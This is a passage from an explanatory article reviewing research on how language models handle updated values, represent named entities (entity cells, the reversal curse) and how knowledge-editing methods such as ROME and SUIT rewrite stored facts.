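These errors are weak evidence of stale binding. In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached its output limit before finishing its answer. In the other 13, it named an item that had been in the slot earlier, but almost any wrong item would fit that description because 16 items had been changing places for hundreds of operations. In one case that Guo and colleagues examined, Opus traced an item correctly through its 210 most recent moves and then made a mistake in following the chain of swaps, rather than preferring an outdated value. Guo and colleagues don't classify Sol's 31 wrong answers.

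In some shorter logs, some operations took effect only when a later line confirmed them, like the conditional move in the Ann and Bob example. Opus got 12 of 17 right, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it happened, but the sample is too small to show a real difference. Reasoning models did much better on planning tasks with revised requirements. Four of them chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts, and their other answers were missing or invalid rather than outdated plans.

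### The current value is still readable

Guo and colleagues tested whether models forget the current value, using 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. They trained a probe on the last layer's vector at the point where the model answers. When the model gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value an average probability of 85 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3 to 6 per cent.

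The models therefore still encoded the current value in most of these cases, although the probe's scores were about 7 percentage points lower than when the models answered correctly. Like any probe result, this doesn't show that the models use the information.

In half of the dialogues, the user later says something like "I am still thinking about" the old value, which a reader could take as a change of mind. When Guo and colleagues replaced this with a statement that the value was "no longer current", Qwen's rate of old-value answers in those dialogues fell from 85 to 26 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell from 19 per cent to zero. Some of the errors in the probe experiment may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous text.

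The clearer wording didn't remove the problem in Qwen. Qwen gave the old value 15 per cent of the time when the statement that it was out of date came early in the dialogue, and 37 per cent of the time when the statement came just before the question. So mentioning an old value can make a model more likely to give it, even when the purpose is to cancel it.

### Attention drift

If the current value is available, the error must arise in selecting it. Guo and colleagues measured how an attention head at the answer position divides its attention between old and current values:

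$$\rho_{\text{old}}=\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}}+A_{\text{current}}}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of attention going to old values was 19 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1 point, which could be chance. In all five models with reliable controls, attention shifted towards the old value in texts that contained a conflicting update, compared with equally long texts that didn't. This shift, called attention drift, also occurred when the answer was right, so it can't be the whole cause of the errors.

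Guo and colleagues then tested which parts of Qwen2.5-7B affect the choice. They took 120 overwrite texts that the model got wrong and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. The same values stayed in the same places, but they no longer competed for the same variable, and the model answered correctly. Moving activations from the successful run into the failed one gave these results:

| Part replaced | Share of the difference recovered |
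|---|---|
| Vectors in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Vectors in late layers | 78% |
| Keys at the old assignments | 49% |
| Key at the current assignment | −21% |

The late layers might matter only because they already hold the finished answer. The keys are more informative because they determine how well a token matches the query. Replacing the old assignments' keys recovered about half the difference. Replacing the current assignment's key made the old value more likely. So the error depends partly on old assignments matching the question too well.

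Pythia-160M makes similar errors and is small enough to test one head at a time. Removing the heads that pushed it most strongly toward old values corrected 38 per cent of its old-value answers on new texts, compared with 9 per cent for random sets of heads from the same layers. The two heads measured most closely failed mostly by attending to the wrong place. The information they copied from the current value hardly differed between right and wrong answers.

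### How four old values can outweigh one

The softmax formula from the comparison of the table and the log shows how old values accumulate. Suppose Ann has lived in five cities, and an attention head gives her current city a score of 1 and each of the four old ones a score of 0. The current city's share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+4e^{0}}=\frac{2.72}{6.72}\approx 0.40$$

The old cities get 15 per cent each, or 60 per cent together. With only one old city, the current city would get 73 per cent. The current city's score is the same in both cases, so the head can fail to pick out the current value even when no information about it has been lost.

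In Guo and colleagues' simplified one-layer model, the probability of answering with a value equals that value's share of attention. That model would name one of Ann's old cities 60 per cent of the time. But in most of their experiments, the program always picked the most probable token, which in this example would be her current city because it still has the largest single share. Accumulation alone therefore doesn't explain the errors. Either one old value must outscore the current one, or other parts of the network must add to the old values' influence.

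In Pythia-160M, attention heads can score an old value above the current one. When the model failed, one head scored the strongest old value 0.26 higher than the current value on average, and another scored it 6.31 higher. The most recent value has no guaranteed advantage, because RoPE rotates queries and keys by position and the match between them rises and falls with distance. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a single rotation that repeats every ten tokens. A current value one token away gets about six times as much attention as an old value five tokens away. If both are five tokens further back, the old value gets about six times as much as the current one. Real heads combine many rotations, and training can teach a model other ways to recognise the latest value, so the example shows only that position alone doesn't guarantee the right choice.

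### Redirecting attention

If misdirected attention causes the errors, redirecting it should correct them. Guo and colleagues added a number $\beta$ to the current value's score in selected attention heads and subtracted $\beta$ from the old values' scores. In the example with five cities, setting $\beta$ to 1 would raise the current city's lead from 1 to 3 and its share of attention from 40 to 83 per cent.

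The table compares the percentage of correct answers before the change, after it, and with a written reminder of the current value in place of the change. The method adjusted $\beta$ to each text for the first five models and used a fixed $\beta$ for the last two.

| Model | Original | Attention redirected | Written reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 | 678 of 711 |
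| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 69 | 88 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 42 | 99 | 13 of 491 |

At least 98 per cent of the answers that were already right stayed right. Applying the change at random positions had almost no effect, and reversing it lowered accuracy. These results support the view that attention to these values influences the answer.

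The method is seriously limited as a practical repair because a separate program must first find the current value by matching the dialogue against known phrases, and that program could answer the question itself. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and Guo and colleagues chose its settings using dialogues with the same templates and vocabulary as the test. They tested it only on direct questions about the value, so their results don't show whether repairing Ann's city would also correct the answer about the river there, as it should.

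### Which old value comes back?

The studies differ on whether models return the first value or the most recent old one. In the overwrite task, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B favoured the most recent old value. With two old values, it returned that value in all 54 of its errors. With eight, it did so in 44 per cent of its errors, whereas choosing at random among the eight would give 12.5 per cent. With 64 old values, GPT-4o made seven errors, and in each it returned one of the two most recent.

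Chattaraj and Raj report the opposite when there are few updates. With three values per category, the old values that models returned were on average near the start of the sequence, at 0.12 on a scale from 0 (start) to 1 (end). As the number of values grew, the average moved towards the middle.

Wang and Sun found a third pattern. With few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the current one. As updates increased, the wrong answers came from further back in the sequence. With the most updates, many were among the earliest values, and others had never appeared in the text. The results with few updates agree with Guo and colleagues but not with Chattaraj and Raj, so the number of updates can't reconcile all three findings.

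Differences between the tests may explain more. Chattaraj and Raj open each text with a block of 46 first values, which could make those values stand out, while Guo and colleagues ask about one variable among unrelated lines. Chattaraj and Raj also combine errors from 54 models. Average accuracy was 94 per cent with three values, so the weakest models probably made most of the errors in that condition. Repeating an old value also matters. In the preference dialogues, when the user mentioned an old value again, that value made up at least 94 per cent of the old-value answers from Qwen and Llama. Running the same models on both designs would show which of these differences matters.

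### Corrected statements

An old value can also influence a model after an explicit correction. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." After the words "To confirm, the meeting is on", he compared the probabilities of the two days. In a control text, the opening sentence put a dinner on Thursday instead, so that the model had still read the word. The pull of the old value is

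$$R=\left[\log\frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{corrected}}-\left[\log\frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{control}}$$

In eight of nine models, the pull was towards the old value. It multiplied the odds of the old value over the new one by about 1.8 in Qwen2.5-32B, where it was weakest, and by nearly 10 in Qwen3-8B-Base. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the corrected statement instead reduced those odds by a factor of about nine. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a strong pull towards the old value.

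Ding concludes that eight of the models still "prefer" the corrected value, but $R$ only compares two texts. A model can have a positive $R$ and still assign Monday a much higher probability than Thursday.

Ding also blocked attention to test how the old value reaches the answer. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the original statement left the pull intact, but blocking all later tokens' attention to it removed the pull. Those later tokens, including the correction itself, must have carried the old value forward. In the other three models, blocking only the answer's attention to the statement halved or removed the pull.

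He found a similar effect with sentences that mislead the reader, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A reader first takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then has to revise this at "ran". Models given such a sentence became more likely to treat the noun in a later sentence as an object. In the two largest models tested, replacing the vectors at "the deer" removed almost all of this effect. Because of causal masking, "ran" could not change those vectors.

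Ding infers that adding a correction works less well than deleting the original statement. Deletion isn't always possible in a conversation, and systems that keep facts in an external memory can also retrieve outdated records.

### Does the new value replace the old?

If a model stores a fact in a slot and overwrites it with each update, the number of past values should not affect its accuracy. In the table program, Ann's row holds one city whether she has moved twice or fifty times. If the program sometimes failed to overwrite the row, it would return an old city, but its error rate would depend on how often the latest overwrite failed, not on how many times Ann had moved before. Most of its errors would return the city just before the current one.

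Qwen2.5-7B behaves differently. It makes more errors when texts of the same length contain more old values, and with eight old values, it gives the most recent old value in fewer than half of its errors. Both results are consistent with the model keeping a log of values but having an unreliable rule for finding the latest entry. The sentence "Ann has moved to York" also has no token for Leeds where the model could place a removal tag like the one in the box task.

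GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro give answers that meet the criterion for simple overwriting, at least up to 256 old values. They may be finding the latest value more reliably or writing it down as they reason, neither of which requires erasing the old values.

A model that only selects the latest value can also answer correctly at one point and wrongly later, even if the fact has not changed again. Guo and colleagues found this in Pythia-160M. They took dialogues in which the model gave the old value and replaced the attention key at the update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93 per cent of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9 per cent when it came after the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again.

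## How known individuals are stored, and whether each is stored once

Ann exists only in the texts that mention her, and a model's record of where she lives lasts only as long as its activations. Barack Obama, by contrast, is named in so many training texts that a model's weights hold facts about him before it receives a prompt. Those weights could contain one permanent record of him, like Marcus's code for cat 32, or several partial records, so that the model can retrieve a fact about him by one route but not by another.

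### From a name to a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Barack Obama's wife is". In outline, the early layers combine the parts of the name, so that the vector at "Obama" represents Barack and not Michelle. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add many associated facts to that vector, which might include Hawaii, the Democrats and Michelle. Information that the sentence is about a wife also reaches the last token, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" use this information to extract the right fact from the vector at "Obama".

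Causal masking hides later words from earlier positions, so when "wife" follows "Obama", the model has to add facts about Obama at his name without information about which one will be needed. The vector at the name is therefore a bit like a temporary file on Obama, which the model fills from its weights each time his name appears.

The permanent storage behind that file is spread across different parts of the network. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that extract an attribute often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the MLPs don't supply everything. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that several independent mechanisms each raise the probability of the right answer, and that one alone may be too weak to produce it. For example, one part of the network might raise the probability of anything to do with Obama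 while another raises the probability of wives' names, and "Michelle" becomes the most likely answer because both parts support it. No single component would then hold the fact that Obama is married to Michelle.

### When facts attach to a name

A fact can also be stored in the weights without being attached to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction*, using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birthday, university and employer. They trained small models on the biographies, then trained them further on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

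When the training data had only one biography per person, always with the facts in the same order, the models could reproduce the biographies but failed almost all the questions about the other half. More training on questions didn't help. When each person had several biographies that differed in wording and order, the models answered nearly all the questions correctly.

Probes suggested why. After training on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read a person's facts from the vectors at the name, but when the model had seen only one biography per person, much of this information was readable only just before the model had to produce the fact. If every text gives the birthday, then the birthplace, then the university, a model can learn to predict the university from everything before it. This lets it recite the text but not answer "Where did she study?", because the question doesn't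 include the birthday or birthplace. When the order varies, the name is the most reliable clue to each fact.

When the training data contained several varied biographies of a group of "celebrities", models also got better at answering questions about people who had only one. Training can therefore teach models to attach facts to names in general. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, and we should most expect it to work for famous people, whom many texts describe in many ways.

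### Entity cells

If facts attach to a name, a model might have a compact internal code for the person it refers to. Neuroscientists have long debated a similar idea, that a single "grandmother cell" in the brain might respond to one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons in the MLPs of seven language models. A neuron here is a pattern, stored as a row of $W_1$, paired with an output, stored as the matching column of $W_2$. They call a neuron an entity cell if it responds to one entity and gives access to facts about it.

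To find Obama's cell, they used prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation to a value $z$, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeded the neuron's average on 399 general prompts. Each neuron then got a stability score

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z)+\epsilon}$$

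where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with values of 10 and 12 on two prompts has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. One with values of 0 and 20 scores only 10, because its response depends on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell.

Yona and colleagues did this for 200 popular entities: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, mostly films and television series. For 99 per cent of these entities, the candidate was in one of the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers.

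They then multiplied the candidate's activation by numbers from 1 to −3 and measured recall. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities.

In a further experiment on those 131, they replaced the name with "X", making the prompt "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the vector at "X" to the average vector for many entities, so that it stood for no one in particular, and then activated Obama's cell there. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable.

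With the real names in the prompt, the model met this standard on 109 of 262 questions. On those 109, activating the right cell produced a correct answer 63.3 per cent of the time. Using the average vector alone produced correct answers to two questions (1.8 per cent), as did activating a different entity's cell. Activating five neurons instead of one made almost no difference.

An entity's neuron doesn't seem to depend on one spelling of its name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was further trained on instructions, had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities.

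An entity cell resembles Marcus's code more closely than a binding ID does, because it stays with the same entity from one text to the next. But Yona and colleagues describe it as an access point to facts stored across the network, so it isn't itself a record of the entity.

### How much do the cells explain?

The clear results come from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many cells passed each test in five of the models. An entity's cells passed the injection test if activating them restored at least 30 per cent of the probability that the answer had with the real name present, and did clearly better than the controls.

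| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Injection succeeded as often in OLMo-7B as in Qwen, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also impaired recall about the control entity. In the four models outside the Qwen family, a changed form of a name led to the same top neuron in only 30 to 50 per cent of attempts, with ten attempts per test. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, gave weaker and noisier results.

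Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the 63.3 per cent figure comes after several rounds of selection. It excludes the 69 entities whose neurons failed the suppression test and the questions that the model couldn't answer with the name present. For each entity, Yona and colleagues also tried strengths from 1 to 200 times the neuron's usual departure from its average and kept the one that worked best, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Pushing a neuron to 200 times its usual departure may have effects that never occur in ordinary text.

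The scoring rule is also lenient. If the cell raised the probability of every word connected with Obama, whatever the question, "Michelle" might reach the top five without the model having retrieved the fact that she is his wife. Yona and colleagues mention this kind of priming as a possible effect of scoring only the first token.

Suppressing the neuron also does more than silence it, because multiplying its output by −3 makes it push the vector three times as hard in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that this interference disrupts recall of one entity, but the model might still recall many of the facts about that entity if the neuron were silent.

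Yona and colleagues used two prompts per entity to choose a neuron, and warn that this may make the results for individual entities unstable. A neuron that barely responds can outscore one that responds strongly if its two values happen to be close. For example, values of 2.00 and 2.02 give a score of about 404, compared with 121 for the neuron with 10 and 12. The score may also favour early layers, where the vector at a name contains less information from the surrounding text and so is likely to vary less between prompts.

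Some different entities share a top neuron. In Yona and colleagues' list, Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads the neurons at the end of the name, so these neurons may respond to the word more than to an individual. That can't be true of every top neuron, because Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

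### Several names for one individual

Misspellings and translations of a name are usually easy to recognise, but names that look nothing alike are harder to connect. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* measures whether five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, make this connection. The researchers ran the models on sentences about real people, places and organisations, and compared the vectors at each mention. If a model represents mentions by the individual they refer to, the vectors for one entity should cluster together, away from those for other entities.

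The researchers gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the name's vector from the second copy, so that the vector could draw on the whole sentence despite causal masking. Their score combines the share of vectors in an entity's cluster that belong to that entity with the share of the entity's vectors that fall inside the cluster. A perfect score is 1.

For entities with several names, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, averaged over easy and hard cases. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.30 before the first layer to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declined, perhaps because the later layers prepare to predict the next word. Scores were lower for entities whose names had little in common. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 for Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as Taugrés.

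These scores need the same caution as a probe's results. Before measuring the clusters, the researchers reduced each vector to 20 dimensions, using the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. The vectors clearly contain information about who is meant, since random vectors with 20 dimensions scored almost zero. But the result doesn't show that the model uses those dimensions, or that it retrieves the same facts under both names.

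### One name for several individuals

The opposite problem is a name that belongs to more than one individual. In the clustering study, models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on shared names. These scores don't show that shared names are easier than multiple names for one individual, because the researchers grouped the data differently for the two tests. In Llama-2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed before the first layer and had separated by layer 8.

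A model that represents two people separately may still merge them in its answer. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about different people, places or things with the same name, followed by a question that could apply to any of them. One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2 7B merged the two men, replying that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4, which gave complete answers most often of the five models tested, covered every individual with the name in about 38 per cent of cases, and in 58 per cent after seeing two examples of complete answers.

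Newer models are much better at telling apart people who share a name when they are given details about each person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) asked five models whether two names from sources on the Mongol Empire and its neighbours belonged to the same person. The models could also answer that the evidence was ambiguous, which counted as wrong. Five of the pairs were identical names for different people, such as two women called Oghul Qaimish. Given only the names, the models got none of these right in 25 attempts. When each name came with a short description of the person's dates, relatives or office, they got 24 right and answered that the evidence was ambiguous in the other case.

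The zero exaggerates the failure. Given only names, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to decide on 96 per cent of the 316 pairs in the wider test, and it was right about every pair it did decide. Nobody can tell from the name "Oghul Qaimish" which woman it means, so declining is sensible. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, never declined, so it must have wrongly merged all five pairs.

Qwen3-8B was also the only one of the five models that did worse with the names than without them. Of the 108 pairs with descriptions, it judged 94 per cent correctly when given only the descriptions and 88 per cent when given the names as well. With the names added, it merged ten pairs of people it had correctly kept apart. The overall drop could be chance, but every error it made with both names and descriptions was to treat two different people as one. For this model, similar names sometimes outweighed clear evidence that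 the people were different.

Both tests supply the distinguishing facts in the prompt, so they show little about what is stored in the weights. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) examined stored knowledge more directly in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They asked GPT-5.1 for facts about an entity, then for facts about every entity in its answers, and so on until they had 38 million facts. A request for facts about "Munich" can produce a mixture of facts about the city and the 2005 film, so they added a short description to each request, such as "a 2005 historical drama thriller film". They also gave each entity an identifier outside the model. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities, about 132,000 of which shared a name with another entity.

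Hu and colleagues attribute these mixtures to language models having no native representation of entities. They don't test that claim, and the clusters and entity cells are evidence against it. "Munich" without context is ambiguous to people too. A description was usually enough, which suggests that GPT-5.1 can keep the facts about the two Munichs separate when something other than the name identifies which one is meant.

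### The reversal curse

An individual can also appear on either side of a fact. If Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone, Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith. On Strawson's map, one line between two dots records both facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that language models don't store facts this way. The researchers trained models on invented sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random name.

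"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. For example, Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and far more texts name him first.

The reversal curse affects facts stored in the weights. When the prompt contains the sentence about Hawthorne, a model can answer the reversed question, because attention can connect "Abyssal Melodies" to the composer's name in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same limit with their biographies in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*. Models that could state facts about a person could not name the person from those facts unless the training texts had also put the facts before the name.

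A model can store as two facts what a person knows as one. If its training texts include both "Barack Obama's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle Obama's husband is Barack", it may learn each separately, and nothing about how it stores them ensures that they agree.

### A failure of binding?

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer an explanation. (Boshi Wang and Huan Sun are not the Wang and Sun who wrote *Unable to Forget*.) They first tested whether a standard transformer can learn reversal at all. Instead of words, they gave it one learned vector for each entity and each relation. The training data contained both directions of every fact about one group of entities, so that the model could learn the rule. For another group, it contained only one direction, and they tested the model on the other.

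Wang and Sun gave a model a score of 1 if it ranked the right answer first, one half if second, one third if third, and so on. With 50,000 entities in the group used for learning the rule, the average score was about 0.95 at every depth from 1 to 18 layers, so transformers can learn to reverse facts. But when they gave every entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models to predict the next token, accuracy fell to zero.

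They suggest two causes, one of which is inconsistency. A model's lower layers form a representation of Tom Smith when it reads his name, and its upper layers form another when it is about to produce his name. Ordinary training does nothing to make the two match. A fact stored as a link from the input representation of Mary to the output representation of Tom therefore doesn't help the model answer a question that starts with Tom, because that question uses Tom's input representation.

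Their other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one person also changes the representation of another. Suppose an MLP layer produces vector $a$ for Tom Smith and vector $b$ for Tom Jones, using neurons with activations $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Leaving aside the residual stream and the offsets, one training step with error $L$ and step size $\eta$ changes Tom Smith's vector by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}-\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

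The first term is the correction for Tom Smith. The last term is a correction meant for Tom Jones, and its size depends on how much the neurons active for the two men overlap. If $\alpha$ is (1, 1, 0) and $\beta$ is (0, 1, 1), then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$ and $\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ are both 2 and $\alpha\cdot\beta$ is 1, so Tom Smith's vector gets half as much of Tom Jones's correction as Tom Jones's own vector does. The overlap comes from their shared first name, and the two men may have nothing else in common.

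### The remedy and its price

To test the effect of inconsistency, Wang and Sun changed the prediction target to the representation that the model's own lower layers give to "Mary Stone", which the model also has to distinguish from those of other entities. The model now uses the same representation when it reads about Mary and when it predicts her. They based this on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) proposed by Yann LeCun.

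The models could then reverse facts that they had seen in only one direction. The average score was 0.86 with one layer for recognising names and one for processing them, but 0.23 with three layers for recognising and eighteen for processing. The score also fell when more entities shared each first name or surname, and in deeper models it was close to zero when twenty entities shared each one. Both results fit with entanglement, which should get worse when names are similar and build up from layer to layer.

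Making the layers wider helped only a little. Replacing the last recognition layer with a memory layer helped much more, even though the wider network had almost as many parameters in use. A memory layer has a very large number of neurons but activates only a few at a time, and in effect it gives each name its own vector. The memory layer wasn't enough on its own, since a standard transformer with one still failed to reverse anything.

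The repaired models could also attach a newly inferred value to a name. Given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model can work out that Z is 8, but it has to store that as a fact about Z to use it later. In problems with hundreds or thousands of such facts, the repaired models did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts. The repaired models had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained for this one task, while the other two were general models from 2025.

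The experiments show that the two changes together are enough to remove the curse in small models with artificial data. They are weaker evidence about what causes it in large models, because Wang and Sun didn't compare the input-side and output-side representations of a real person in a model such as Llama. Yona and colleagues didn't make that comparison either. They looked for Obama's neuron where the model reads his name, and no one has tested whether the same neuron matters when the model is about to produce "Obama". A model could reliably recognize every spelling of his name through a single neuron and still be unable to name him when given a fact about him.

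Wang and Sun say that their remedy relies heavily on human help. The designer has to know where the network represents entities, and the memory layer works because every name in their data belongs to exactly one entity. They add that the layer would hinder learning where one entity has several names. If a friend called Samuel starts calling himself Mark, a model with this layer would begin with a separate vector for Mark and would have to learn from further text that the facts about Samuel also apply to Mark.

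## Changing a stored fact and what should follow from it

A knowledge edit is a small change to a model's weights that alters one fact the model learned in training. Researchers usually write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Alice, father, Bob", and the edit replaces the object.

### A new father for Alice

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that Alice's father is a man called Carol instead of Bob. Her date of birth should stay the same, and a list of Carol's children should now include her. It is less clear what should happen to her mother. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, use the rule that a person's mother is her father's spouse. Their method asks the model who Carol's spouse is and, if the answer is Mary, makes Mary Alice's mother. That could be right if the couple adopted Alice, but not if the old record simply named the wrong man:

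| Reason for the change | Alice's mother | Alice's siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Carol and Mary adopted her | Mary, in law | Carol and Mary's children join the list |
| The old record named the wrong man | No change | Carol's children join the list, and Bob's stay only if they have the same mother as Alice |
| Her mother married Carol, and the record counts stepfathers | No change | Carol's children become stepsiblings |

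Dong and colleagues describe a similar problem with siblings. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the edit doesn't determine which of their two fathers that should be. The method can represent both options and leave the choice to the user.

Even Ann's address has this problem. An edit written as "Ann, city, York" doesn't show whether she moved there or the old record was wrong, whereas "Ann has moved to York" does. If she moved, the model should still give Leeds as a place she used to live.

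### Why the edit doesn't define the right result

Philosophers have long debated how a rational person should revise other beliefs after learning something new. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that knowledge editing faces the same unsolved problem. In one of their examples, a model is edited to state that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so the edit doesn't determine what the model should now answer about Obama's nationality.

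Hase and colleagues take Bayesian probability as their standard. If $w$ stands for a possible explanation of the edit about Alice, the probability that Mary is her mother should be

$$P(\text{Mary}\mid \text{edit})=\sum_w P(w\mid \text{edit})\,P(\text{Mary}\mid w,\text{edit})$$

If Mary is the mother only in the case of adoption, and adoption has a probability of 30 per cent, then the probability that she is the mother is 30 per cent. Someone who thinks adoption is more likely should give a higher figure. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same edit. To judge a model's answer, we would need to know what probabilities it assigned before the edit.

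An edit also lacks the context that people use to interpret a claim. A typical edit pairs the prompt "The Space Needle is in" with the new answer "London", without a source or any evidence. Hase and colleagues add that a model trained on many people's texts may represent many people's beliefs, so it may be unclear whose belief the edit changes. It is also not obvious that predicting words in a fixed set of texts teaches a model to revise its beliefs, although they cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources.

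Some consequences are certain despite these arguments. For example, Alice should be among Carol's children however the change came about. Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. In this world, for instance, a person's place of study made certain occupations more likely by a known amount. They trained a model on sentences about this world, edited it, and found that its probabilities consistently differed from the calculated ones. Vague standards therefore can't be the only reason edited models seem inconsistent.

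### How ROME rewrites a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) in 2022. Let $W$ be the last matrix in the MLP formula given earlier, and let $k$ be the activations that enter it. ROME treats $W$ as a memory that maps a key $k$ to a value $v = Wk$.

As Park, Kim and Jo (2025) explain in *SUIT*, methods of this family assume that the key represents the entity, while the value represents the relation and the attribute. They record the key at the last token of the entity's name, averaged over several opening phrases. They then search for a new value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The remaining step is to find a change $\Delta$ such that $(W+\Delta)k=v^*$. The smallest one is

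$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Every row of $\Delta$ is a multiple of the same vector, which is what "rank-one" means. Suppose Alice's key is (1, 0), the value for Bob as her father is (2, 0), and the value for Carol is (0, 2). The old matrix, the change and the new matrix could be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

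The new matrix turns Alice's key into (0, 2), as intended. But suppose another person, Dan, has the key (0.6, 0.8). The edit unintentionally changes his value from (2, 0.8) to (0.8, 2). His value changes by 60 per cent as much as Alice's because his key overlaps with hers.

The editor can avoid this by replacing $k^{\top}$ in the formula with another vector $u^{\top}$:

$$\Delta=\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

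This still gives Alice the right value. If $u$ is (4, −3), which is at right angles to Dan's key, his value stays at (2, 0.8). ROME chooses $u$ to reduce the effect on keys that occur often. AlphaEdit, a later method, confines the change to directions that a sample of unrelated facts hardly uses. A real model has keys for far more names than a layer has dimensions, so no $u$ can be at right angles to all those keys.

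The side effects build up over many edits. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and counted an answer only if the model produced it in full. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once, and SUIT is their own method. The scores are percentages:

| Method | New fact | New fact, question reworded | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
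| MEMIT | 76 | 74 | 28 |
| AlphaEdit | 97 | 89 | 31 |
| SUIT | 100 | 90 | 74 |

SUIT removes the part of each key that many entities share. This part accounted for 81 per cent of the edit's effect on questions about other entities in AlphaEdit and 2 per cent in SUIT, measured by squared length in the first edited layer. Even so, after 5,000 edits SUIT kept fewer than 20 per cent of the other facts.

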